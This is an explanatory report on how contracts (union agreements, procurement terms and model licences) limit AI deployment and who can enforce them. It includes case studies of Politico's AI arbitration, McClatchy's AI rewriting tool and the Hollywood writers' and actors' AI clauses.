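# Contract limits on how AI is deployed, and whether they give affected people oversight

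## What contract limits on AI are and how they are enforced

Some limits on artificial intelligence come from contracts rather than from laws or regulations. Unions negotiate them with employers, governments include them in purchasing terms, litigants agree to them in settlements, and companies attach them to the AI services and models they supply. A deployment restriction is a contract term that forbids, delays or sets conditions on a use of an AI system. An affected party is anyone whose work, rights or treatment the system changes. How far a restriction protects an affected party depends first on who signed the contract.

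In 2026, Eastern Illinois University and a staff union agreed to a memorandum that rules out layoffs of union-represented staff "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools", according to a toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026). If the university bought a tutoring system and then cut the post of a lecturer the union represents, the union could rely on that written promise. Suppose instead that a city buys software that flags missed rent and recommends evictions in housing it owns. The city may have obtained good promises from the seller about accuracy and appeals, but a US court would most likely not let a tenant sue to enforce them, because she is not a party to the contract.

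### Kinds of clause

American unions have long bargained over workplace technology. Equitable Growth (2026), a Washington research centre, describes provisions that limit invasive tools, require notice or consultation, and restrict how employers may use technology they already have. Public buyers, film producers and model developers have their own terms, and eight kinds of terms recur across these contracts.

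| Kind of term | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Ban | The employer will not lay off any employee because of generative AI. |
| Prior notice | The employer will tell the union in writing 90 days before it introduces an AI tool. |
| Duty to bargain | If the union asks, the employer will negotiate over the tool before anyone uses it. |
| Consent | The producer will not make an AI copy of a performer's voice without her written agreement. |
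| Human review | A caseworker will check every automated refusal before it takes effect. |
| Payment | The producer will pay the performer an agreed rate each time it uses the copy. |
| Disclosure | The seller will tell the city which of its products contain AI. |
| Audit right | The city may inspect the system's logs and test its error rate once a year. |

Contract limits on AI differ considerably in strength. An employer that has promised only notice may deploy an AI system once the notice period ends, and one that has promised to bargain can often deploy it if talks fail. Unions commonly ask for both in a notice-and-bargain clause. A ban stops the use itself, as does a consent term unless consent is given. An audit right does not limit use of the system, but the other promises can be hard to check without one. The AFT's template language for its local unions includes a right to audit generative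 AI systems. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) recommends that public buyers ask for audit rights, exportable logs and a credible way out of the contract.

Whether a limit applies can also depend on a few words. The Eastern Illinois memorandum covers a layoff only if it is the "direct result" of a generative AI tool, so a university that moved teaching to software could argue that falling enrolment caused the cuts. Similarly, an older Belgian collective agreement requires employers to inform and consult workers when new technology has significant effects on jobs or working conditions (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026), but an employer can dispute that the effects are significant.

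### Who may enforce a contract

As a rule, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Lawyers call the relationship between them privity. LibreTexts' *Third Party Beneficiaries*, an open textbook chapter, describes an exception for people outside the contract whom the parties intended to benefit from its performance. If Ann pays Ben to paint Carla's house as a present to Carla, and Ben never turns up, Carla can sue him as a third-party beneficiary. A neighbour who hoped the painting would raise the price of his own house is only an incidental beneficiary and has no claim.

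City purchases of AI are government contracts, which are harder for outsiders to enforce. Members of the public are generally only incidental beneficiaries of these contracts, according to RVCC's *Third-Party Rights*, a college law text. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies, Inc*, decided by California's Supreme Court in 1974, companies had promised the federal government that they would train and employ disadvantaged jobless people. Some of those people sued when the companies did not provide the jobs. They lost because nothing in the contracts made anyone liable to them for damages, and the judges regarded the jobs as a means to a public purpose, not as a gift to the people who would have held them.

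The U.S. Supreme Court ruled the same way in *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), although the outside parties there seemed to have a stronger case. Drug makers had signed agreements with the federal health department that capped their prices for clinics serving the poor and named those clinics as the recipients of the discount. A county that ran several of the clinics sued nine companies for overcharging. The Court refused to hear the claim on its merits because the agreements only repeated duties already in a statute, and Congress had left enforcement of that statute to the department. A suit to enforce the contract would in effect have been a suit to enforce the statute. The clinics would also have had difficulty proving their case, because federal law barred the department from disclosing what each manufacturer charged. The department's inspector general had estimated that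 clinics overpaid by $3.9 million in a single month.

A city could still try to give the tenant a right to sue by writing one into its contract with the seller. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether an agency may do this, and in both cases the judges noted that the contracts had no such wording. Even with that wording, the city and the seller could usually change or cancel the benefit later, unless the tenant had already sued, relied on the promise to her detriment, or accepted it at their request.

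Workers under a collective agreement are much better protected. The agreement is a binding contract between an employer and a union, and it covers every worker in the bargaining unit, including those who never joined the union. In *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court described the employee as entitled to its benefits "somewhat as a third party beneficiary", even if he would have settled for less on his own. So an employer cannot avoid an AI clause by making separate deals with individual workers. However, the union usually controls the claim. Under *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), also a Supreme Court decision, it may drop a worker's complaint as long as its conduct is not arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith.

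### The US duty to bargain

Even without an AI clause, a private employer with a unionised workforce must bargain with the union before changing working conditions. The National Labor Relations Act requires it to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", and the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, enforces this duty. The employer must meet the union, hand over the information the union needs to understand the problem, and consider the union's proposals, but it need not agree to anything. If the talks reach deadlock, the employer may go ahead with the change, and the union may strike. Separate statutes cover public employees.

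It has been uncertain whether the duty to bargain covers a decision to replace people with AI since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). A cleaning company employed about 35 people at a nursing home in Brooklyn and was losing money there after its weekly fee fell from $500 to $250. The cleaners had recently voted for a union. The company gave them three days' notice, turned down the union's request to talk, and left. The Court held that the company had no duty to bargain over the decision to leave, but did have to bargain over its effects, such as severance pay, while bargaining could still achieve something.

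Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test, an employer must bargain over a business decision that costs jobs, as opposed to its effects, only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. A footnote leaves open how the test applies to automation, which is to be decided on the facts of each case. The Court also contrasted the cleaners' case with *Fibreboard* (1964), in which a manufacturer had to bargain before it gave its maintenance work to a contractor. In *Fibreboard*, the same work continued in the same plant, and the company invested no capital and wanted cheaper labour. An employer that replaces its help desk with a chatbot subscription looks much like that manufacturer. One that rebuilds its whole operation around AI, at great expense, looks more like a firm changing what business it is in, and would have a better argument for deciding without bargaining.

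A contract can require bargaining here even if the statute does not. An employer and a union may include a subject in an enforceable agreement when the law does not require them to bargain over it, although neither may insist on its demand to the point of impasse. A clause requiring notice and bargaining therefore settles in advance the question that the 1981 footnote left open.

It also makes a union less dependent on the Board, whose rules shift with its membership. OnLabor (2024) reported that in December 2024 the Board dropped a looser test from the first Trump administration and ruled that an employer may change conditions unilaterally only where the union has clearly and unmistakably waived its right to bargain. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Board's Republican majority declined to make employers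 compensate workers when they unlawfully refuse to bargain while contesting a union's election victory.

### Three routes from breach to remedy

Collective agreements normally send disputes to grievance arbitration, where a private judge decides whether someone broke the agreement. Suppose a call centre starts scoring its staff with AI without giving the notice its contract requires. A worker or union steward files a grievance, usually against a short deadline. Managers and union officials then meet, often at two or three levels of seniority. If they cannot settle, the union demands arbitration. The two sides choose an arbitrator under the agreement's rules and present witnesses and documents at a hearing. The arbitrator then issues a written award, which may order the employer to stop the scoring, go back and bargain, or pay lost wages, depending on the agreement. A dispute over AI at the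 news outlet Politico followed this process.

If an employer refuses to take part in arbitration or to comply with an award, the union can sue in federal court under section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act. The law review note *Right of Union to Sue on Collective Agreement Under Section 301* explains that this section permits suits for breach of a contract between an employer and a union, regardless of the amount at stake. The court does not rehear the case. Since *United Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel & Car* (1960), judges have had to uphold an award that "draws its essence" from the agreement, even if they would have interpreted the agreement differently. This deference makes a win quick to enforce, but it leaves a union that loses on a vague AI clause with almost no way to appeal, so the union has to wait for the next round of bargaining to change the wording.

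When the buyer has the complaint, enforcement is less formal and leaves much more to discretion. Suppose the seller of the rent software quietly drops the human check it promised on eviction notices. The housing department first has to find out, from an audit, the logs or a tenant's complaint. It then sends a notice of breach and typically gives the seller time to fix the problem. If the seller does nothing, the city can withhold payment, end the contract or sue for damages. The tenant cannot use the contract to make the city do any of this, and any damages go to the city. Officials who chose the software, or who now depend on it, may prefer to let the matter drop.

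A seller's usage terms limit what its customers may do, so when the government is the customer, it can be the party accused of breach. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, explains that under ordinary US federal contracts, a company in dispute with the government typically has to keep performing and seek relief later, usually money. Some military AI deals appear to fall outside those rules, which leaves the company with whatever dispute procedure it negotiated. The company may have a right to withdraw its technology, but by the time it does so, the use it objected to has already happened.

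A licensor, such as a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, can sue a user for breach of contract if the user accepted the terms. It may also have a claim for copyright infringement, which is useful because courts can grant injunctions as well as money under copyright law. A licence permits copying of a protected work on certain conditions, so a user who breaks those conditions is copying without permission. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). The copyright claim works only if the broken term is a condition of the permission rather than a separate promise, and only if copyright protects what was copied. It is unsettled whether copyright protects the numerical weights of a trained model.

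Detecting violations is probably the bigger obstacle. Many model licences contain behavioural-use clauses, which ban named uses and require every user to pass the same bans on to later users. But a downloaded model runs on the user's own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. A person harmed by a banned use is again not a party to the contract.

### Contracts beside regulation

Supporters of contract limits argue that they can be adopted quickly, because a union or a city can write a clause into its next agreement without waiting for a legislature. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026) notes that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement, while the institute's own proposals to Congress have not been enacted. The institute, which favours stronger unions, also argues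 that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs and what protection they need. A newsroom agreement, for example, can turn a statute's general requirement for "human oversight" into a rule that a journalist must check AI-assisted copy. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, the particular contribution of bargaining is to turn minimum rights into rules for a specific workplace.

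Another argument is based on consent. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that systems which allocate housing or benefits exercise public power, and that communities subject to that power should be able to authorise or refuse the systems through their own representatives. They would let tenant councils contest, shape and sometimes veto software that screens tenants or flags nonpayment. Their argument is constitutional, but a negotiated clause is one practical way for a group to give or withhold consent. They concede that nobody has settled how far a council's veto could go before becoming an unlawful handover of public power, and they leave the standing of unions open.

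Critics point out that contracts reflect bargaining power. Marciniak describes how large AI suppliers can govern privately, through contract terms that decide socially important matters and that the people affected cannot realistically negotiate. Workers rarely have the expertise or leverage to challenge a complex system alone. Unions correct for this, but only for the people they cover, and most American workers have no union contract. Existing agreements often do not cover temporary, subcontracted and freelance workers. Even the Center for American Progress' pro-union *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* says that high union membership is sometimes not enough, and proposes bargaining across whole sectors.

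Contract limits are also private arrangements. Outsiders may never see the full text of a deal, arbitration awards often go unpublished, and the parties can rewrite a term between themselves. Tillipman objects that agreements between a government and a single supplier bind only those who signed, and lack the public deliberation and durability of a statute. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that the most consequential limits on the US government's use of AI are now in one company's terms, which voters cannot change. In a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) finds that the government itself fails to secure adequate audit rights when it buys AI through commercial channels.

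These last objections apply most strongly to deals between states and companies. They apply less strongly to union agreements, which representatives of the affected workers negotiate. The objection that contracts have narrow coverage is harder to answer. The usual reply is that contracts should add to a legal minimum rather than replace it. In Germany, for instance, the law gives works councils, which a workplace's employees elect, consultation and consent rights that they can use as a basis for negotiation.

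### Five questions to put to any clause

Much of this disagreement is about how clauses work once someone breaks them, which varies by contract. Five questions can be used to compare contracts on this point.

1. Who can invoke the limit: the affected person, a representative, or only the buyer or seller?
2. How does a breach come to light? An audit or a required notice may reveal it, or everyone may have to wait for a leak.
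3. Who decides the dispute?
4. What remedy follows? An order to stop is worth more to most affected people than damages paid to somebody else.
5. Does the limit last, or can it expire, or disappear when the parties or the government change their minds?

A limit is enforceable by affected people if they, or a representative who answers to them, can invoke it, if someone other than the organisation using the AI decides the dispute, and if a remedy that stops the use or repairs the harm arrives while the limit is still in force. It is auditable if someone independent of that organisation can find a breach by inspecting records, logs or the system itself. A clause can easily be one without the other. Everyone at Eastern Illinois would notice a layoff, and the union could contest it, but the evidence of whether software caused it would be in the university's own files. The union could test the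 university's account only if its contract or labour law let it see those files.

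## Politico: a notice and human oversight clause goes to arbitration

In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico, a US political news company, had broken its contract with its journalists by launching two AI products without notice, bargaining or human oversight. The case was one of the first American labour arbitrations over AI in journalism. Six months later Politico agreed to shut down both products.

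The PEN Guild, a unit of the national NewsGuild union, represents journalists at Politico and its energy and environment publication, E&E News. They unionised in October 2021 and bargained for 20 months before reaching their first collective agreement, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. Members ratified the three-year deal in 2024. It contained some of the news industry's first contract language on AI. By July 2026, 85 to 90 contracts had explicit AI terms, the NewsGuild's president told Axios in *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

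### What the contract required

One of the AI article's two main rules is a notice-and-bargain clause. It requires Politico to give the union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that "substantively materially impact job duties or could lead to layoffs", in the wording of the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). An employer can argue for a long time about whether an effect on someone's duties is material. But for layoffs, the union only has to show that a tool could lead to them, which is much easier than proving a layoff was the "direct result" of AI, as the Eastern Illinois memorandum requires.

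The other rule covers how Politico uses AI after adopting it. As quoted in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human Editorial Standards*, the rule applies when "Politico or its employees" use AI to "supplement or assist in their newsgathering", such as "the collection, organization, recording or ...". Any such use must comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight". The rule does not specify how much oversight is enough, or whether an editor has to look at the output before readers do.

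The contract also provides extra severance pay for AI-related layoffs, according to *AI in Court* (Reiber, 2025). Reiber is a union member who interviewed workers involved in the dispute.

### Live Summaries and Report-Builder

Politico first used Live Summaries during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, and again during the vice-presidential debate that October. The feature posted running AI summaries of each event near the top of Politico's homepage. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's Stylebook bars, and the feature also attributed political actions to the wrong people, according to the NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The union said Politico then removed the errors quietly instead of following its normal corrections procedure.

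Accounts differ on how far editors were involved. MediaPost's *AI Fail*, which calls the summaries tool LETO, described it as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. The arbitrator found that the summaries went out with no human editing, outside the normal content system. Both accounts could be true if editors had the power to step in but did not do so in time.

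Capitol AI Report-Builder went live in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's expensive professional service. When a subscriber asks about a policy topic, the tool draws on Politico's archive to write a report of about 500 words. The report has a headline and cites journalists' bylined stories, but no editor reviews it.

Tani (2025), in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, reported that staff soon tested the tool by asking what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. The tool answered that the weavers were worried about a data privacy proposal and that the plumbers supported a bill on taxing tips. Another of the tool's reports described the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the US abortion rights ruling, as something that might still happen. The Supreme Court had overturned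 it in 2022, and Politico had broken the news of the decision months ahead.

The questions about weavers and plumbers were meant to trick the tool, so they do not show how often it misled a lobbyist with a real question. The abortion error is harder to excuse. Politico's product team corrected it, along with some others that journalists had flagged. The company told Tani that subscribers had requested a customisable summary of its content more than any other feature, that they had been "thrilled" with the early results, and that the product was a work in progress.

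### Politico's defence and the arbitrator's answer

Politico argued that neither tool came under the contract's AI article. Workers told Reiber that the company at first called the convention summaries "just transcripts" and said the feature did not affect reporters' jobs because reporters do not transcribe things. Presumably, this meant no notice was due. For both products, the company also argued that the journalists' contract did not cover any tools from its technology and business departments.

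Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, defended Report-Builder at the hearing. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) relays the main exchange from a transcript obtained by the journalism site Nieman Lab. Asked whether he would publish some of the faulty output as articles on Politico's site, Schatz said no, because its presentation of the information did "not reflect reality". But he maintained that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" and was not subject to the newsroom's standards, because engineers had built it and editorial staff did not review what it wrote. This reasoning is circular as an answer to a rule about human oversight, since it uses the lack of review to argue that no review was necessary.

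The defence also needed a narrow reading of "newsgathering". If the word means finding things out, a product that rearranges published stories for subscribers does not gather news. Politico's leaders had made a related point before the hearing by comparing Report-Builder to a search engine for existing reporting. The contract's wording gave this reading some support. It refers to AI that assists Politico or its employees in "their newsgathering", and arguably nobody at Politico is gathering news when a subscriber requests a report. But the rule names Politico as well as its employees, which makes it hard to confine to the newsroom, and "organization" of information is a fair description of what Report-Builder does with the archive. The union had the better argument, but it was not certain to win on Report-Builder.

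The arbitrator found for the union on both products. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the NewsGuild's parent union, said Politico had breached the contract by failing to give 60 days' notice to bargain and by using new technology to perform tasks without human oversight. The arbitrator called some of Report-Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. He wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if speed was the goal, but that "as used in these instances" it could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work. Because he limited that judgment to these instances, it does not rule out an AI product that editors check.

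The arbitrator must have rejected, in some form, the claim that the contract doesn't cover product teams, since otherwise he could not have found that the oversight rule was broken. His reasoning is less clear. AI CERTs, a vendor's blog and a weak source, reported that he rejected the claim and regarded summarising live events as newsgathering, whichever department runs the code.

Most of the public detail about the award comes from the union, which had reason to select the most favorable passages, but the result is not in dispute. Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, printed the full message that Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, sent to staff. "We respect the decision that was made," they wrote, and they promised to meet the company's commitments under the contract.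 They did not defend the two products or concede the union's criticisms of them. Most of the message was about how quickly the company had to adapt to AI.

The union calls the award a precedent for the whole industry. Arbitrators elsewhere may find it persuasive, but they interpret the contract in front of them and do not have to follow it.

### Twenty-one months to a shutdown

| Date | Event | Months since first grievance |
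|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Live Summaries covers the Democratic convention; the union files its first grievance | 0 |
| October 2024 | Live Summaries covers the vice-presidential debate | 1 |
| March 2025 | Politico launches Report-Builder | 7 |
| 11 July 2025 | The arbitrator holds a hearing | 11 |
| 26 November 2025 | The arbitrator issues the award | 15 |
| 22 May 2026 | The union announces that Politico will shut down both products | 21 |

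The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* dates the grievances over both products to August 2024. That date cannot be right for Report-Builder, which launched in March 2025. Tani, writing in June 2025, dated a complaint about the company's use of AI to "earlier this year". So the 21 months apply to the Live Summaries complaint, and the Report-Builder complaint took 14 months at most.

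The grievance did not stop Politico from deploying AI. Politico ran Live Summaries again at the debate, about a month after the union first complained, and then launched a second product without notice while the first dispute was still open. The only documented uses of Live Summaries were at the convention and the debate, about six weeks apart. Politico had apparently dropped the feature before the settlement, in which it agreed not to revive it. The arbitrator ruled on the feature a year after the election it covered.

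Report-Builder was available for much longer: about eight months before the arbitrator found it in breach, and apparently another six months afterwards, since Politico only agreed in May 2026 to close it. Subscribers could therefore buy unreviewed reports for roughly 14 months.

Union leaders and Politico managers spent those last six months negotiating a remedy. By the union's account, they met repeatedly after the arbitrator decided that Politico had broken the contract. None of the union's announcements mentions an order to take the products down or any payment to the journalists. "We won the arbitration, and then we won the remedy," said Amos Laor, general counsel of the Washington-Baltimore News Guild, the PEN Guild's local. If the talks had failed, the union would probably have needed another ruling before it could force Report-Builder offline.

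The dispute over Live Summaries lasted more than half the length of a three-year contract, which is slow for software. A company could easily launch a product, make money from it and replace it in that time. Lost wages can be repaid late with little harm, but a late award cannot supply the notice and bargaining that should have come before a launch, or correct what readers have already read.

### Why the union got more than the clause promised

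The AI article does not give the union a veto, so Politico could probably have launched Live Summaries if it had given 60 days' notice and held good-faith talks. Unionised staff at EdSource, a nonprofit that covers education in California, have sought a veto. In April 2026 they rallied for a contract requiring both the union and management to approve generative AI tools, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

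At Politico, the oversight rule probably had much of the effect of a veto. The company could have remedied the missing notice by giving it late and bargaining. But Report-Builder would still have needed human oversight, and its selling point was that subscribers got a report at once. Having an editor read every report would have made the product slower and far more expensive. This plausibly made a shutdown easier for Politico to accept, although the announcement came from the union and does not give the company's reasons.

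The union also had unusually good evidence. Live Summaries appeared on the homepage, where people who knew the Stylebook well were bound to read them. Report-Builder was behind a paywall, but staff could query it themselves, and they printed out the worst answers and taped them to a wall in the newsroom in Rosslyn, Virginia. Staff could therefore find the breach without an audit right. If Politico had bought a tool to rank reporters by productivity or advise managers on which beats to cut, the 60-day clause would still have applied, but the journalists might never have known about the tool.

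Readers and subscribers were given wrong information, but only the journalists could bring this case, because their contract made editorial standards a term of employment. Laor argued that journalists' reputations and ability to do their jobs depend on the integrity of what the newsroom publishes, and that ethical standards are therefore part of labour rights. Here the interests of journalists and readers coincided, but the union would not have been obliged to act if they had differed.

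### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

A similar dispute at McClatchy, which owns about 30 American newspapers, began when Kristine Sherred, a food reporter at the Tacoma News Tribune, noticed that the paper had republished a colleague's story about a local man who rides with his golden retriever in a motorcycle sidecar. The new version ran a few weeks after the original, in choppier prose and without the colleague's byline. Sherred sent the link to other union members, and they eventually learned that McClatchy had put the article through its Content Scaling Agent, a tool built on Anthropic's Claude model that rewrites stories for different lengths, formats and audiences. Phillips's *AI, meet CBA* reproduced this account in September 2026 from the Northwest Labor Press, a union-oriented newspaper.

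As at Politico, McClatchy's journalists found out about the AI-generated items by seeing them published. A reporter at the Tri-City Herald told The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, that union members then checked dozens of these items on McClatchy's sites and found errors in many of them. One list confused Point Ruston, a waterfront development, with the city of Ruston. Others credited the Herald with community guides that local organisations had produced as publicity.

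The journalists in Washington state were in a weaker position than the PEN Guild because they were still bargaining over AI terms. The union had proposed that humans direct and review all AI-generated content. McClatchy's counter-offer applied this only where the content "substantially relies" on the work of humans, and Sherred told the radio reporter Lauren Gallup (2026) that the meaning of that phrase was unclear. A company could use such wording to exempt a great deal, perhaps including lists that an AI system compiles from other websites. Talks in Idaho made some early progress. An opinion writer at the Idaho Statesman told the Columbia Journalism Review, for its report on the sidecar story, that the company had agreed to a few AI provisions after some back-and-forth.

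Journalists at other McClatchy papers acted without waiting for new contract language. On 27 March 2026, more than 30 union members at the Sacramento Bee told managers that they would withhold their bylines from anything the tool produced, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. By 21 April, the unions at the Bee, the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star had filed grievances, TheWrap reported in *More Stories, More Inventory* (2026). If those cases take as long as the PEN Guild's first grievance, arbitrators will rule in the summer of 2027.

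The Washington and Idaho unions went on strike for a day on 26 May 2026, after more than a year of negotiations. Their members, 52 people at five newspapers, had ratified a contract by early July, KNKX (2026), a public radio station, reported. Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) lists its AI terms:

- McClatchy may not publish anything generated by AI without human review.
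- It must tell readers when it uses AI.
- It may not use AI to impersonate journalists.
- It may not force union members to rely on AI as a source of fact, or discipline them for a chatbot's mistakes.

The review term is better drafted than Politico's. It covers everything AI generates, so McClatchy could not easily avoid it by arguing that a product is not "newsgathering" or that engineers built it. It also requires review before publication, while Politico's contract requires only that AI use "involve" oversight. Sherred considered the AI language the best in any of McClatchy's unionised newsrooms. But none of the reported terms limits layoffs or requires notice of a new tool.

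On 10 September 2026, about two months after the ratification, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications. They made up about 40% of its NewsGuild-represented staff, according to the NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). Patton's *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (2026) reports cuts of up to 30% of all staff at papers in Miami, Kentucky and the Pacific Northwest. The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, according to Mills Rodrigo's *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (2026).

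The timing made many journalists suspicious, but it does not show that AI replaced the people who left. In its message to staff, McClatchy spoke of investing in reporting that is "difficult to replicate". Even proof that AI had replaced people might not have helped the unions in Idaho and Washington, because their reported AI terms cover what the company publishes, not how many people it employs. Politico's contract would at least have required notice and bargaining over a tool that could lead to layoffs, and extra severance if it did. The Statesman must still have a human review whatever AI writes for it, but it now has one editor and eight reporters to do that along with all their other work. It also has fewer people who would recognise a colleague's story if it reappeared without a byline.

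## Hollywood: consent, pay and disclosure terms for writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, won their first contract terms on it that autumn, and extended those terms in 2026. Each negotiated with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services. Politico's contract mostly set procedures for introducing AI. The Hollywood contracts do some of that too, but they rely more on payment terms meant to ensure that a studio saves little by using AI in place of a writer or an actor.

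### Why an AI script earns a studio no discount

Written By, a guild magazine, describes the worry in 2023 that studios would give more work to fewer writers. For instance, a studio could have ChatGPT draft a screenplay and then hire a writer to fix it for a rewrite fee, which is far lower than the fee for a new script.

Article 72 of the guild's 2023 agreement, which *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces in full, prevents this saving by stating that AI is not a person. AI therefore cannot be a "writer", and the text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's name for the work that earns writers pay and credit. A company may not require a writer to use a program that writes, such as ChatGPT, but it may require software that does not, such as a plagiarism checker. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent and must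 follow its policies, but what she writes with that consent counts as her own work.

One of the contract's own examples shows how the definition affects pay and credit. A studio gives Writer A only an AI-generated screenplay and tells her to rewrite it. Because the AI text does not count as assigned material, the studio owes her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a supplement for working without assigned material. The AI text also does not count as source material for screen credit, and it cannot disqualify her from "separated rights", which include payments for sequels. If the studio then hires Writer B to rewrite her version, B receives the rewrite minimum, and A's script counts toward credit under the guild's rules.

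In the first year of the 2026 agreement, a writer earns at least $150,139 for a high-budget screenplay with a treatment (a prose outline), according to a rate sheet from the AMPTP (2026). The WGA puts the new minimum for a "page-one" rewrite, in which a writer replaces substantially all of a script, at $57,500 for a high-budget film. An ordinary rewrite pays less. Writer A's assignment includes no treatment, so her minimum is below $150,139, but it is still well above a rewrite fee.

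Writer A can claim this money only if she knows that AI wrote the script, so the contract also requires disclosure. The guild describes this duty more broadly than the contract does, telling members in *Writers and Artificial Intelligence* that employers must disclose any AI-generated material they provide, including notes. The contract's clause applies when a company gives a writer unpublished AI text and instructs her to use it "as the basis for writing literary material". A studio could argue that the clause doesn't cover AI-written notes on her second draft because she isn't using them as the basis for her writing.

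The word "unpublished" leaves another gap. A studio could publish an AI-written story online and then hire someone to adapt it, as if it were a novel. The companies promised not to publish AI text for the purpose of evading the clause, but the guild would have to prove that purpose. Article 72 removes one financial reason for using AI to write the first draft, but it does not forbid studios from generating scripts or set a minimum number of writers.

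### Notice of training licences

In 2023 the guild demanded a rule that material covered by the agreement "can't be used to train AI", according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The final agreement left that question open. Each side reserved its legal rights, so the guild can still argue that training on a script requires permission from a writer who kept rights in it.

In 2026 the guild obtained a duty to give notice. The memorandum that the WGA (2026) and the studios agreed in April requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it grants a licence that meets all of these conditions:

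- The licence goes to a third party that is not affiliated with the company.
- It provides for payment to the company.
- It allows the use of literary material covered by the agreement to train a generative AI system.
- The system is public-facing and commercially available.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

If the guild asks, the company must then meet it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements.

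A studio can comply with all of this and still license every script it owns over the guild's objections. The clause does not require it to ask the guild or the writers for permission, or to wait for the outcome of a meeting. Granting the licence triggers the notice requirement, but the clause sets no deadline, so the guild may first hear of a deal after both companies have signed it. An arbitrator could order a company to give notice or hold a meeting, but the clause contains no standard for deciding what writers should receive, and the words "if any" allow for no payment. The guild might argue that labour law separately obliges studios to bargain over such payments. The memorandum preserves both sides' rights under that law but does not resolve the question.

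The conditions also exclude some obvious cases. Amazon Studios and Apple Development, both on the memorandum's list of companies, belong to corporations that build their own AI models. If Amazon trained a model on its own studio's scripts, the guild would have no right to notice under this clause, because no unaffiliated party would be involved. The clause also would not require notice if a studio commissioned a model purely for internal use, or if an AI developer copied scripts without a licence.

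TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* explains why the clause sets no price. People familiar with the talks told the outlet that the studios did not want to fix payments for AI licences while none of them was about to sign one. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had recently ended after OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator. The guild also had a more urgent problem in its health plan, which had lost $122 million from its reserves in two years. The guild won a projected $280 million in new contributions from the companies, which its leaders called their most significant accomplishment.

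The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* concluded that licensing writers' work for AI training would now be "slightly more onerous", which is about right. Members still approved the whole agreement by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, the WGA (2026) announced on 24 April, without giving the turnout. The agreement lasts until 1 May 2030, so if studios begin selling training licences in 2027, the guild may have to work with the licensing clause for about three years.

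### Consent to digital replicas

Actors had to protect their faces and voices as well as their jobs. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) sets out when a producer may make and use a digital replica, an AI-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness.

A producer that wants to scan an actor for a replica must normally give her at least 48 hours' notice and get her consent in a passage that she signs or initials separately. The time she spends being scanned counts as work. The producer also needs her consent to create new footage with the replica, based on a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. To use the replica in a different film later, the producer must get her consent again and negotiate a separate payment. It generally cannot get that consent when it first hires her, except for planned series such as trilogies.

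Pay for the use of a replica depends on how many days the actor would have needed to film the scenes herself. If a producer hires an actor for one day and then uses her replica in scenes that would have taken her four more days, it owes her four more days at her daily rate. She also earns residuals, the payments for later showings, as though she had performed those scenes herself. Better-paid actors may get nothing extra. If an actor in a major role on an hour-long show works three days and her replica does the equivalent of three more, her original fee already covers both. The producer itself estimates the number of days, in good faith and using objective criteria.

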